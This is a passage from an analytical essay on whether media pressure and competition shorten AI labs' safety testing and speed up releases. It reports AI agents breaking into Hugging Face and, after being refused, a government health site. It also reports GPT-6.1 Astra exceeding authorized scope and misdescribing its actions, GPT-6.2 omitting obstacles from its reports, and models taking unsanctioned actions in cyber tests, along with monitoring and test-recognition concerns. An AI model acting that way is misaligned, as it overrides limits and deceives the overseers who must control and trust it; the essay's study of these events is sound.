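| GPT-4 (March 2023) | About six months | OpenAI, cited by Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* | Calendar time for safety research, risk assessment and repeated changes to the model |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | About a week | The Washington Post | Calendar time for safety tests before the launch |
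| o3 (April 2025) | Days, and under a week for some | The Financial Times, relayed by City AM | Time that some staff and outside groups had, possibly with a checkpoint |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 27 days | OpenAI | Calendar time from the first warning about its cyber abilities to release |

These figures measure different things, so we can't conclude from them that OpenAI cut testing by 96%, from six months to one week. The six months for GPT-4 included work to improve the model as well as testing. The o3 figure is how long particular testers had, and others may have started earlier. Astra's 27 days exclude any testing before August 7 and include days when some tests could not run. On August 18, a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs were still on hold while OpenAI moved them to more secure systems.

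Calendar time is also a poor guide to effort. Six people testing a model for one working week put in as many hours as one person testing it for six. The larger team may find more faults because its members try different things. But extra people can't make a laboratory study finish in a week, and they don't help much if a fault appears only after long use. Staff hours also don't show which version the testers had. Someone could spend a month on an earlier checkpoint and only one day on the model the public will use.

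Even so, testing time probably did fall between GPT-4 and o3. If testers were still discovering GPT-4's dangers after two months, they must have had some version of it for at least that long, while some testers of o3 had less than a week. Both figures roughly measure how long testers had access, so the comparison doesn't depend on how much of the six months went into improving GPT-4.

Outside groups may eventually provide better figures. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. If these organizations publish the date they received each model and whether it was the final version, we could compare one release with the next.

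### Why did the time fall?

According to The Decoder, the people who spoke to the Financial Times said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. One person who knew about the testing of o3 also cited customer demand: "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster". None of the people quoted in these accounts blamed press coverage. This is only weak evidence that coverage had no effect, because testers may not know how executives chose their deadlines. They could be wrong about competitors for the same reason.

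The timing also fits poorly with the idea that being called behind was the main cause. DeepSeek had raised doubts about OpenAI in January 2025, but accounts of the investigation mostly described a company trying to stay ahead. OpenAI had also compressed GPT-4o's testing a year earlier, well before journalists wrote that Google had overtaken it. A figure for GPT-5.2's testing time would be especially useful because it would show whether testing became even shorter after coverage turned against the company.

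Automation explains at least part of the fall. A team that already has automated tests doesn't need to write them again for the next model. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said that experts would still carry out slower studies to check that those tests measured the right things, and a deadline threatens these studies most. OpenAI also warned in the framework that any single measurement of what a model can do gives a lower bound, because people may later find ways to get more out of the model. A quick automated test can therefore show that a model is dangerous, but it is much weaker evidence that a model is safe.

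Smaller steps between models could be another innocent explanation. If a new model differs only slightly from one the company has already tested, most of the earlier results still apply. Under OpenAI's framework, a model adapted from one below its danger threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to expect a significant jump in ability. OpenAI also expects most releases to need few new safeguards. This could justify a fairly short test of GPT-5.2, which came out only a month after GPT-5.1.

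That explanation doesn't work for o3, which was a large step by OpenAI's own description. The same framework gives the move from o1 to o3 as an example of a "generational model improvement". OpenAI published that description the week after the Financial Times reported that some testers of o3 had only days to test it.

Frequent releases also make long tests harder to schedule. A company that releases a model every two months and tests each for six has three models in testing at any time, and each is two generations old when it comes out. OpenAI attributed its faster pace to advances in reasoning, which let it improve models with less training than before. A company without rivals could make the same technical advances but save the improvements for one release a year. OpenAI chose to release them as they came, and competition is an obvious reason for that choice. The frequency of releases is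 therefore partly an effect of competition, and can't fully replace it as an explanation for shorter testing.

By 2026 OpenAI was also doing more of its checking during training. Its new monitoring system examines a model's internal activity each time the model produces a token (a word or part of a word). It passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, and the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. If a company finds faults during training, the weeks just before release matter less, so a short final test isn't necessarily a bad one.

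But this can't explain what happened in 2025, because OpenAI described the monitoring system as new in August 2026. It introduced the changes after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The monitoring looks for misbehavior by the model itself, so testers still have to check whether a stranger could persuade the finished product to help with a weapon.

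These explanations probably account for much of the reduction in testing time, but they don't address the complaint that testing had become less thorough. Several insiders made that complaint, and the company was defending itself when it disputed them. The missing fine-tuning results support the insiders. Competition is most likely the reason for the part of the cut that automation doesn't explain. OpenAI has since shown that it can slow down. Most recently, Parks (2026) reports in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* that it held back a newer version of Astra that didn't reliably stay within what users had authorized.

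### Did Altman try to skip a safety review?

On May 6, 2026, jurors in Musk's lawsuit watched a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI ran with Microsoft. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

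Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports that Murati then checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that what he said and what Altman said "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure that the model went through the board. On her account, then, the review took place, and this is not a case of a company releasing an untested model. But OpenAI might easily have skipped the review, since it depended on one executive deciding to check what another had told her.

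Other accounts from the trial are harder to reconcile with this. Tasha McCauley, a former director, testified about the same kind of false statement but named the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a copy of a Business Insider report. The report links the review to a launch in India, which may be a confusion with Microsoft's earlier test of GPT-4 on Indian users. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, Piedmont Exedra reported. If Murati was talking about GPT-4 Turbo, she and Molo can't both be right. Murati's account is better evidence because she was testifying under oath about what she did herself, while Molo was asking a paid expert to assume certain facts and comment on them.

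Altman seems not to have answered Murati's specific claim that he misreported the legal department's advice. In cross-examination, Molo asked Altman whether he told lies to advance his business interests, and Altman said no. Molo then went through accusations from former colleagues, including Murati and McCauley. Altman asked him to cite particular testimony and said he was unaware of some of the allegations, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*. A written record of the legal advice, if one exists, would show whether Altman misreported it. He may also have misunderstood the advice, though Murati didn't describe it that way.

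Murati described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related". She later founded a company that competes with OpenAI, but she had opposed the board's decision to fire him, so she wasn't simply an enemy. Neither she nor McCauley is reported to have said why Altman would have wanted to avoid the review. He may have been in a hurry, or thought the model too similar to GPT-4 to need another review. Without knowing his motive, we can't infer much about competition from the incident, or anything about press coverage. At Google, by comparison, reviewers completed their evaluation of Bard before a manager reportedly overruled it.

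### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety policies take competitors into account. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it relax safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model. This clause is based on marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds. If a rival's chatbot already gives anyone usable instructions for a cyberattack, blocking those instructions in ChatGPT prevents fewer attacks, because an attacker can go to the rival. OpenAI wrote that a release like this would limit how far its own safeguards could reduce the risk.

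The obvious danger is that each company will relax its rules because another has. OpenAI said it would stay more protective than the other developer "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", and would share information to show that it was doing so. This condition would help somewhat if two companies both followed it, because the less protective one could never use the other's conduct as an excuse to lower its safeguards further. But a developer with no such rule could lower its safeguards at any time, and the others could then lower theirs to just above that level.

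OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers rivals in ordinary approvals. When it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it weighs, among other factors, the risk that other developers' models already pose. The framework requires OpenAI to acknowledge publicly when it uses the special clause, but doesn't require this for the routine judgment. A competitor's weak safeguards could therefore make approval easier without outsiders learning of it.

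Neither rule allows OpenAI to shorten testing because a rival has a better product. Anthropic's policy is more relevant to falling behind. In February 2026 the company revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's framework, and dropped an earlier commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards did not keep up with its models. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This is a reason to worry about actually being behind, since a company that trails badly has less influence over how others build AI. A company that was actually ahead would not have that reason to continue, even if the press described it as behind.

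OpenAI made a similar argument in a proposal for shared safety checks, saying that a company that holds back by itself can lose ground to competitors (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants governments to make the companies' voluntary frameworks mandatory and to have outside auditors enforce them (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026). These statements serve OpenAI's interests, because common rules would also slow its rivals, but they are also public admissions that competition puts cautious companies at a disadvantage.

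OpenAI said on August 18, 2026, that it was rewriting the April 2025 framework because its models were reaching danger levels that had been hypothetical when it wrote most of the text in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company wants the new version to cover training as well as release. It's unclear who will do the work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

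OpenAI also has a second set of rules, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law. The chapter on assessing and reducing risk has no exception for what competitors do. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI must add protections before releasing the model. It might therefore be able to relax a safeguard under its own policy but not under this framework. However, the chapter doesn't set a minimum testing time, so OpenAI could still cut a week of testing to launch sooner.

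## When have labs waited despite being called behind?

On September 28, 2026, a day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. For about six weeks, reporters had been writing that OpenAI trailed Anthropic in revenue. The company was also planning to raise $30 billion at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion, according to Palazzolo. OpenAI's decision suggests that being called behind does not reliably make a company release early.

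### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the company's reasons to The Wall Street Journal. According to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026), she said the new model was less lazy than GPT-6 Astra but fell short in two other ways. It didn't reliably stay within what the user had authorized, and there was a problem with "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done". It sometimes described its own actions inaccurately. *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026) quotes the Journal's article, which gave more detail on the first fault. The model would push ahead with a task without asking permission, and would sometimes use outside tools and services even if that might be unsafe.

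Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* includes two researchers' responses to OpenAI's decision. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science in London, found it strange that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly defined staying within scope, and he wanted independent oversight of such decisions. Without definitions or test scores, outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell.

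The coverage describing OpenAI as behind was mostly about sales. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only 25 days earlier, and that model was slightly ahead of its main rival on one of the big indexes. OpenAI therefore had less to lose by holding back its successor than it would have had by holding back GPT-5.2 in December 2025, when Google's model was getting most of the praise. The decision is good evidence that a company can wait while journalists write about its weak revenue, but weaker evidence that it would wait while they wrote that its models were inferior.

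Other coverage gave OpenAI a reason to wait. *你放假，AI在进化* (梁, 2026) reports that on September 24, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health statistics site. The agent had found a way around the site's controls after repeatedly being refused access. OpenAI's agents had also breached Hugging Face in July, and in September Altman had joined Amodei and other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development. After these events, releasing a model known to exceed its authority would have risked far worse coverage than a delay. Nobody at OpenAI gave this as a reason, and the test results alone may have been enough to justify waiting.

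Waiting may also have been good business. 梁 reports that some investment-bank analysts considered it shrewd, because a data leak or sabotage by the model could have led to customer claims, regulatory penalties and a lasting loss of trust. These analysts favored caution, although investors are usually thought to push labs to hurry.

### Two earlier delays at OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra later than it had intended. After finding on August 7 that the model's cyber abilities might be critical, OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI announced that it was pausing some model work on August 18, the same day Wheatley's article about OpenAI falling further behind Anthropic appeared.

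The next day, Axios ran the headline *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Days earlier, Anthropic had said its safeguards were good enough for it to keep up its pace, so the headline made a safety delay look like a defeat. OpenAI still took another 15 days to release the model. It first gave access only to a limited set of organizations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

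OpenAI said it used the time to strengthen and test protections against cyber misuse and unauthorized actions by the model. This is a stronger case of restraint than GPT-6.1 because OpenAI had written the rule into its Preparedness Framework more than a year before the model triggered it. But we don't know how long the delay was, because OpenAI never published the original release date.

The other delay came in July 2025, less than a week before OpenAI planned to release an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and modify. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek were well ahead in open-weight models, as OpenAI hadn't released the weights of a large language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Altman postponed the launch for more safety tests and wrote, "we are not yet sure how long it will take us". According to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025), it was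 the model's second delay that summer.

Altman emphasized that OpenAI could not take back the model's weights once it had released them, according to OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). This makes waiting more valuable than it is for a chatbot, which the company can correct or switch off. OpenAI released the model on August 5, about three weeks late. It first fine-tuned a version to see how dangerous somebody could make it, an expensive kind of test that the Financial Times had found OpenAI neglecting that April.

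### Did the pressure move to other products?

OpenAI had plenty to launch at its September conference without GPT-6.1 Astra, having promised more than 20 launches in a post on X. Reece guessed that the company had coordinated the Journal's article so that nobody would arrive expecting the new model. This is only one developer's guess, but an interview with the head of safety systems on the eve of the event suggests that OpenAI had some control over the timing of the news.

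The most ambitious launch was dots, an always-on agent. 梁 writes that it has its own browser and cloud environment, connects to business software, and keeps working on tasks such as coding or checking bills while the user is offline. OpenAI also introduced GPT-6.1 Sol, which nearly matched Astra on coding and computer use at a fifth of the price. 梁 writes that people saw Sol as an emergency public relations move.

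An agent that works unsupervised depends heavily on the abilities GPT-6.1 Astra lacked. But the change log in GPT-6 Astra's system card shows that OpenAI ran dots on that older model. In the same card, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorized scope better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did. OpenAI went ahead with a risky kind of product but used the model that had done better on the relevant tests.

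The launches continued through October. Thibault Sottiaux, who is responsible for Codex and ChatGPT, promised that every day for 28 days OpenAI would either ship a clear improvement for most users of its coding and work products or reset their usage limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on October 7, is a safety report for an update to two smaller models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on October 26, is the safety report for GPT-6.1 Terra. The first report has a section on obeying restrictions, and both have sections on deceptive interactions with users, so OpenAI checked these models for faults like those that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

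OpenAI would presumably have launched most of these products anyway, and it can't have built dots in the days before the conference. The launches are therefore weak evidence that the pressure to release something shifted from the flagship to other products. Sottiaux's promise is better evidence because he made it after the cancellation, although he may only have been responding to complaints from users. An internal list of planned launches from before the failed tests would show which ones OpenAI added or moved forward afterward.

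### What came out in November

OpenAI skipped GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 instead. In its launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI said the new version gave better results on demanding work at lower cost. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated November 17, 50 days after the company confirmed the cancellation. If the model came out that day, customers got a new Astra between 17 and 47 days later than they would have under the October plan.

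The new model still had some of the old one's problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the system card reports that the GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when describing their work. This resembles the second fault Jain had described in September. Mowshowitz, who already thought GPT-6 Astra was rather misaligned, argued that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognizing them.

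GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse at this than GPT-6.2, in which case OpenAI fixed most of the problem and released GPT-6.2 with the rest. Or OpenAI may have accepted in November something it had rejected in September, after two months of little revenue growth. Test scores for GPT-6.1 Astra would show which explanation is right, but OpenAI hasn't published them.

### Fear of embarrassing stories

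Press coverage can also slow a company down. In March 2016 Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of its launch, after reporters wrote about its racist messages. That December Microsoft released another chatbot, Zo, which it designed to avoid politics and religion. The Washington Post's January 2023 report on Google and Meta described large technology companies as skittish about chatbots since Tay.

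In August 2022, Meta's chatbot BlenderBot made racist remarks, but Meta defended it and kept it online. In November the company released Galactica, a model for summarizing and writing scientific text. Scientists soon showed that it produced confident-sounding nonsense, and Meta withdrew the public demo after three days. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two weeks later. ChatGPT also made things up, but most of its early coverage was enthusiastic.

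The product explains part of the difference, since people expect more accuracy from a scientific tool than from a general chatbot. But a Google employee told the Post that people also saw OpenAI as newer and thought it had done less wrong than the big companies. If so, Google and Meta had more reason to wait, because the same fault would have brought them worse headlines than it would have brought OpenAI.

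Google had held back its chatbot for years. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that two of its researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pushed to release the chatbot that became LaMDA, and that executives had refused because it didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. The two left in 2021 and founded Character.AI. Google's leaders worried about its reputation, as Dean told employees in December 2022, but they also had a profitable search business to protect. It is therefore hard to separate their fear of bad press from ordinary commercial caution. Early releases pose a similar problem, because a lab that fears being called behind also faces competition.

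Microsoft's Recall is better evidence that criticism can delay a release, because the company had announced a date. The feature was due on June 18, 2024, and Microsoft postponed it five days before, after weeks of public criticism from security researchers. The critics had found real flaws, so even here the press may only have passed on information Microsoft needed.

A company that journalists call slow may fear bad press about having no product on the market, but also about releasing a faulty one. Google seems to have feared stories about a faulty product more until ChatGPT appeared, and stories about its absence from the market more afterwards. By September 2026, OpenAI had good reason to fear a story about another out-of-control agent more than a story about catching up.

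### Apple announced early and shipped late

By June 2024, commentators had been calling Apple late to AI for well over a year. At its developer conference that month, Apple showed a version of Siri that could draw on a user's messages and emails, understand what was on the screen and take actions in apps. Apple then advertised these abilities to sell the iPhone 16, which came out that September.

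On March 7, 2025, Apple said the features would take longer than it had thought and that it expected to release them "in the coming year". It gave the statement to Gruber, the blogger who had criticized Google two years earlier for not shipping. Gruber was furious and wrote that Apple had never shown the features working to the press. Apple pulled an advertisement for the features, and customers sued over the marketing.

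Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said in June 2025 that the company had a working early version of the more personal Siri but that it wasn't reliable enough to release, so Apple had moved to a new design. In January 2026, 19 months after the demonstration, Apple and its rival Google jointly announced that Google's Gemini models would help power the more personal Siri, which they promised for later that year.

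The press kept describing Apple as behind, and the coverage got worse after the postponement. It can't have been enough to force a release, because Apple held the product back for more than a year and a half. It may well have hastened the announcement, because Apple does not usually show features so long before they work, and investors were waiting for it to say something about AI. Nobody at Apple has said that the coverage had this effect. Counting the June 2024 event as a launch would wrongly suggest that Apple rushed the product out.

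### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6

Anthropic was not behind when it revealed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It withheld the model from the general public mainly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it let selected organizations use the model to repair their own systems first. The public waited about two months for Claude Fable 5.

Later tests gave this caution some support. The UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project. Most came from Mythos 5, the restricted successor to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

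Anthropic kept its strongest model off general sale for much of the second quarter of 2026, although it faced competition and had a lot of revenue at stake. It outsold OpenAI for the first time that quarter, and the delay didn't obviously hurt it. The publicity about a model too dangerous to release may even have helped, because customers learned from it that Anthropic had something better than they could buy. Waiting is easier for a leader than for a company that is losing customers, so we might expect leaders to show more restraint.

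The US government also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6, the generation before GPT-6, to some customers later than others. A request like this gives a company a reason to wait that is unrelated to its rank among rivals. If the company is called slow, executives can also deflect some of the criticism by pointing to the government. We therefore can't infer how cautious OpenAI would have been without the request.

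### Staff who don't want the strongest models released

By late 2026, some of the resistance to releases came from inside the companies. On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many people at both companies doubted their most powerful internal models could ever be released safely. These models were far stronger than anything the public could use and had been difficult to contain or control in tests. Some employees expected to solve the problem, while others wanted training to stop.

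Staff were also debating whether to keep future models inside the companies permanently. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal doesn't by itself make it safe.

These accounts are mostly anonymous, and worried employees have more reason to call a reporter than contented ones. Hints about a secret, frighteningly capable model can also be good publicity for a company that is raising money. Still, the accounts fit OpenAI's public decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, and they suggest that press coverage may have the least effect on when the most dangerous models are released. A company that can use such a model for its own research gets much of the benefit without releasing it. That would reduce the pressure to launch, but outsiders would learn very little about how the company had tested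 the model.

### What gave people the power to say no

In most of these cases, people could cite a specific obstacle to release. OpenAI's framework had a written threshold for dangerous cyber abilities, and GPT-6 Astra may have crossed it. For GPT-5.6 the obstacle was a government request, and for Apple it was a product that failed too often to sell. The employees who wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2 apparently could cite nothing as specific, and executives could reply that the model was good enough.

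GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. The company said the model had missed OpenAI's standards, but misreporting its work isn't one of the three dangers that the April 2025 framework tracks, and OpenAI hasn't published the pass mark. An agent that ignores instructions and misreports what it did is also a bad product for the businesses OpenAI wants as customers. OpenAI may have been protecting both the public and its sales.

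The known cases probably make waiting look more principled than it usually is. Companies explain a delay when they can justify it, or when they have to because they had already announced a date. If a company quietly moves a launch from May to July because the model is mediocre, nobody outside hears about it.

A delay also doesn't prove that competitive pressure had no effect. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after it gave up on GPT-6.1, and it might have taken longer if Anthropic had not been ahead of it in revenue.

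## Does bad press change what companies do?

AI companies have made only a few dozen major launches, most of them soon after a rival's release, so it's hard to tell whether a particular news story affected the timing of a launch. Business researchers have looked for the effects of press coverage across hundreds of companies. The closest evidence shows that companies with worse press go on to make larger changes of strategy, but not that they release products sooner.

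### What 40,000 articles showed

Bednar, Boivie and Prince (2013), in *Burr under the saddle*, found that companies made larger changes to how they allocated resources after more negative coverage. They studied 250 companies over four years, picked at random from the 2001 S&P 500, an index of large American firms. To measure negative coverage, they used a computer to search about 40,000 articles from leading business publications for negative words and phrases. The abstract doesn't give the size of the effect.

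A company in trouble is likely to get bad press and also to change its strategy, so the trouble could explain both. The researchers therefore adjusted for each company's performance, size, lawsuits, corrections to past earnings, analyst downgrades, executive turnover and total press attention, according to strategy+business' *A Helpful Prod from the Press Gallery*. In effect, they compared companies that were doing about equally well but had better or worse press.

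This method can adjust only for things the researchers measured, and they didn't measure whether a rival had a better product. Analysts' downgrades would reflect some of the damage a rival does, but Google's executives could try ChatGPT on its first day, before analysts had time to react.

The negative language also included quotations from chief executives and company spokespeople. A similar study of AI companies would count The Information's story about Altman's "rough vibes" memo as bad press for OpenAI. An executive who admits a problem may already be planning to fix it, so some of the articles may have reported the start of a change rather than caused it.

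The researchers left out articles that mentioned more than four other organizations, to limit their count to stories mainly about one company. That made sense for their purpose, but it would have excluded a typical story about the AI race, which might compare OpenAI with Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek.

More importantly, the study didn't measure how fast companies released products, how good the products were, or what happened after the press called a company slow. Most bad press is about something else, such as a scandal or poor profits. The study measured changes in how companies allocated resources, and a company could move a launch forward by ten days without changing that allocation. The study is more relevant to OpenAI's code red, which did move resources between projects. Even then, it measured how much a company changed, and a company can respond to being called slow without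 hurrying. Apple made a large change of strategy when it eventually turned to Google's models for its new Siri, but it didn't release the product early.

### Why outside directors react more

The link between bad press and change was stronger at companies with more independent directors (those with no previous ties to the firm). Bednar says in the University of Illinois' *Research* that this may be because outsiders depend more on other people's judgments of the company, including some from the news. Directors with family or business ties have other ways to find out what is going on.

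Bednar gave the example of JetBlue, an airline that dismissed its founder as chief executive after passengers were stuck on the runway for hours. He said that other airlines had similar problems but JetBlue got most of the bad press, and that its board may have felt it had to do something. The comparison is helpful, although JetBlue's failure may also have been worse than the others'.

Good financial results, especially a high share price, weakened the effect. Bednar's example was Apple, which remained one of the world's most valuable companies despite bad press about working conditions in its suppliers' Chinese factories. Executives can more easily dismiss criticism when the company is making money than when they can already see the same problems in its accounts. The effect of coverage is probably largest in companies with poor results, where it is also hardest to separate from the effect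 of the results themselves.

### Do innovative companies ignore the press?

AI companies may be less sensitive to bad press than the average large firm. *How media coverage elicits strategic change* (Klein, Spieth and colleagues, 2025) studied 96 established firms and found that those whose business depended on offering something new changed strategy less after negative coverage. *Is the era of shaming companies into changing their ways over?*, an IESE Insight article by one of the researchers, gives Netflix as an example of such a firm. It also describes how, when reporters wrote about Tesla's working conditions and crashes of its self-driving vehicles in 2018, Elon Musk attacked his critics and didn't change the company's strategy.

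The article suggests this is because criticism may not threaten what customers value about an unusual company, and because the company's leaders expect people to misunderstand them. It also suggests that bad press may have more influence on companies that compete on efficiency, such as Ryanair. This goes beyond the evidence, because Klein and colleagues found that an efficiency-based business model made no meaningful difference to the response.

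The leaders of an AI lab might react strongly to a story that their lab is behind, even though a lab seems like the kind of company that ignores the press. Being behind means that a competitor now has the newer or better product, which directly threatens a company that sells novelty. The same leaders might ignore criticism of their conduct, such as a story about working conditions. Klein and colleagues didn't test whether companies respond differently to these two kinds of coverage.

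The chief executive's character may matter too. *Responding to Bad Press* (Gamache and McNamara, 2019) examined how sensitivity to bad press about acquisitions depends on whether a chief executive thinks mostly about the past, the present or the future. *Change Of Heart?* (Vijayasankaran, Rao and colleagues, including Bednar) argued that political ideology also shapes the response. An average across hundreds of companies is therefore a poor guide to what one chief executive, such as Altman or Pichai, will do.

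### Attention and long-term work

Press attention could also hurry companies by making managers care more about the next few months than the next few years. *Does the media spotlight burn or spur innovation?* (Dai, Shen and Zhang, 2017) compared news coverage of American companies with their patents between 2000 and 2012. A large increase in coverage (one standard deviation) was associated with 3.6% fewer patents, 7% fewer citations per patent, and a 14.5% lower estimated value for the patents.

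Both flattering and critical coverage reduced innovation. If the same is true of AI, attention itself may make managers focus more on the short term, and it may matter less whether reporters describe a company as ahead or behind. The subject of the coverage did matter, as innovation fell with news about earnings but rose with news about financing, probably because publicity makes it easier to raise money. Lili Dai warned in UNSW's *Why being in the media spotlight can hinder organisational innovation* (2020) that the effect on any one firm needs separate study.

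Financial analysts seem to have a similar effect. In *The Dark Side of Analyst Coverage*, He and Tian (2012) found that moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile in the number of analysts following a company was associated with 10.2% fewer patents the next year and 22.8% fewer later citations to those patents. They also studied companies that lost an analyst because a brokerage had closed or merged, which had nothing to do with the companies' own research. These companies then did better on patents than similar companies that had kept their analysts. Jie He told the University of Georgia that the effect also holds in technology industries.

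He and Tian think the cause is pressure to meet earnings forecasts. They cite a survey of 401 American finance chiefs, most of whom said they would sacrifice long-term value to meet a short-term earnings target. The effect was much stronger when a company was about to narrowly miss its forecast. It was weaker when shareholders had little power over the managers, or when investors who studied the business closely held more of the shares.

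Guo, Pérez-Castrillo and Toldrà-Simats (summarized in Singhvi (2019), *Firms’ Innovation Strategy under the Shadow of Analyst Coverage (Digest summary)*) found that companies with more analysts spent less on their own research but bought more innovation from outside, through acquisitions and investments in start-ups, and got more patents for their effort. A fall in a company's own patents may therefore overstate the harm to innovation. *Analyst Coverage and Corporate Innovation*, by Wang, Liu and Luo, found the opposite of He and Tian's result in China, where companies that lost analysts became less innovative. He and Tian cautioned that they had measured only a net effect, and that analysts may also help innovative companies by explaining them to investors.

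Patents also don't measure when companies release products. A manager who cuts a ten-year project to improve this year's profit may not launch anything sooner. OpenAI's code red doesn't look like an attempt to improve short-term earnings, because the company delayed its plans to earn money from advertising.

Heavy media coverage may make start-ups less likely to change direction. *Too much media coverage can have adverse effects on startups* (Koon, 2025) describes a study by Junbeom Park and Bednar of companies in their first three years, between 2013 and 2020. Some coverage helped the companies experiment, but those with more than 54 media mentions became less likely to change their core technology. Park thinks investors and customers become attached to the product they have read about. Start-ups with venture capital were more sensitive to coverage. OpenAI was already about seven years old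 when it released ChatGPT, so the result doesn't apply to it directly. But a company that has had a lot of publicity for a coming product may also find it hard to abandon or delay it.

### Does hurry cause accidents?

Judson Caskey and N. Bugra Ozel compared workplace injury records with analysts' earnings forecasts and found that companies that met or just beat their forecasts had injury rates roughly 12% higher than other companies. Higher injury rates coincided with cuts in optional spending and higher output per worker, which suggests that companies had spent less on training and supervision or pushed people to work faster (CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017)). The link was weaker where accidents cost companies more, as in states with expensive workers' compensation, and among firms with many government contracts. An AI company whose customers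 would leave after a serious failure has a similar reason to be careful.

But *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that companies with more analysts have fewer injuries, and that their managers are more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. Having many people watch a company may make it safer in general, even if the risk of narrowly missing a target makes it less safe. If so, the effect of press attention on AI testing would depend partly on whether reporters ask about safety or only about who is winning.

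The best-known evidence on rushed approval comes from drug regulation. In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported that American regulators approved more drugs just before their review deadlines, and that these drugs were more likely to have safety problems once on the market. Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple challenged the finding the same year, as did Schick and colleagues in 2017.

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found a similar pattern around dates that have no official force. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators gave 18.64% of approvals in December, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects. With the strictest controls, the American estimate is only marginally statistically significant,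 while the European estimate has stronger statistical support.

The drugs approved in December were no more novel than those approved in other months, and drug companies didn't seem to be timing their applications to get an easier review. Cohen and colleagues think regulators were finishing pending reviews before the end of the year. A hurried reviewer might approve too high a dose or miss a dangerous interaction with another medicine.

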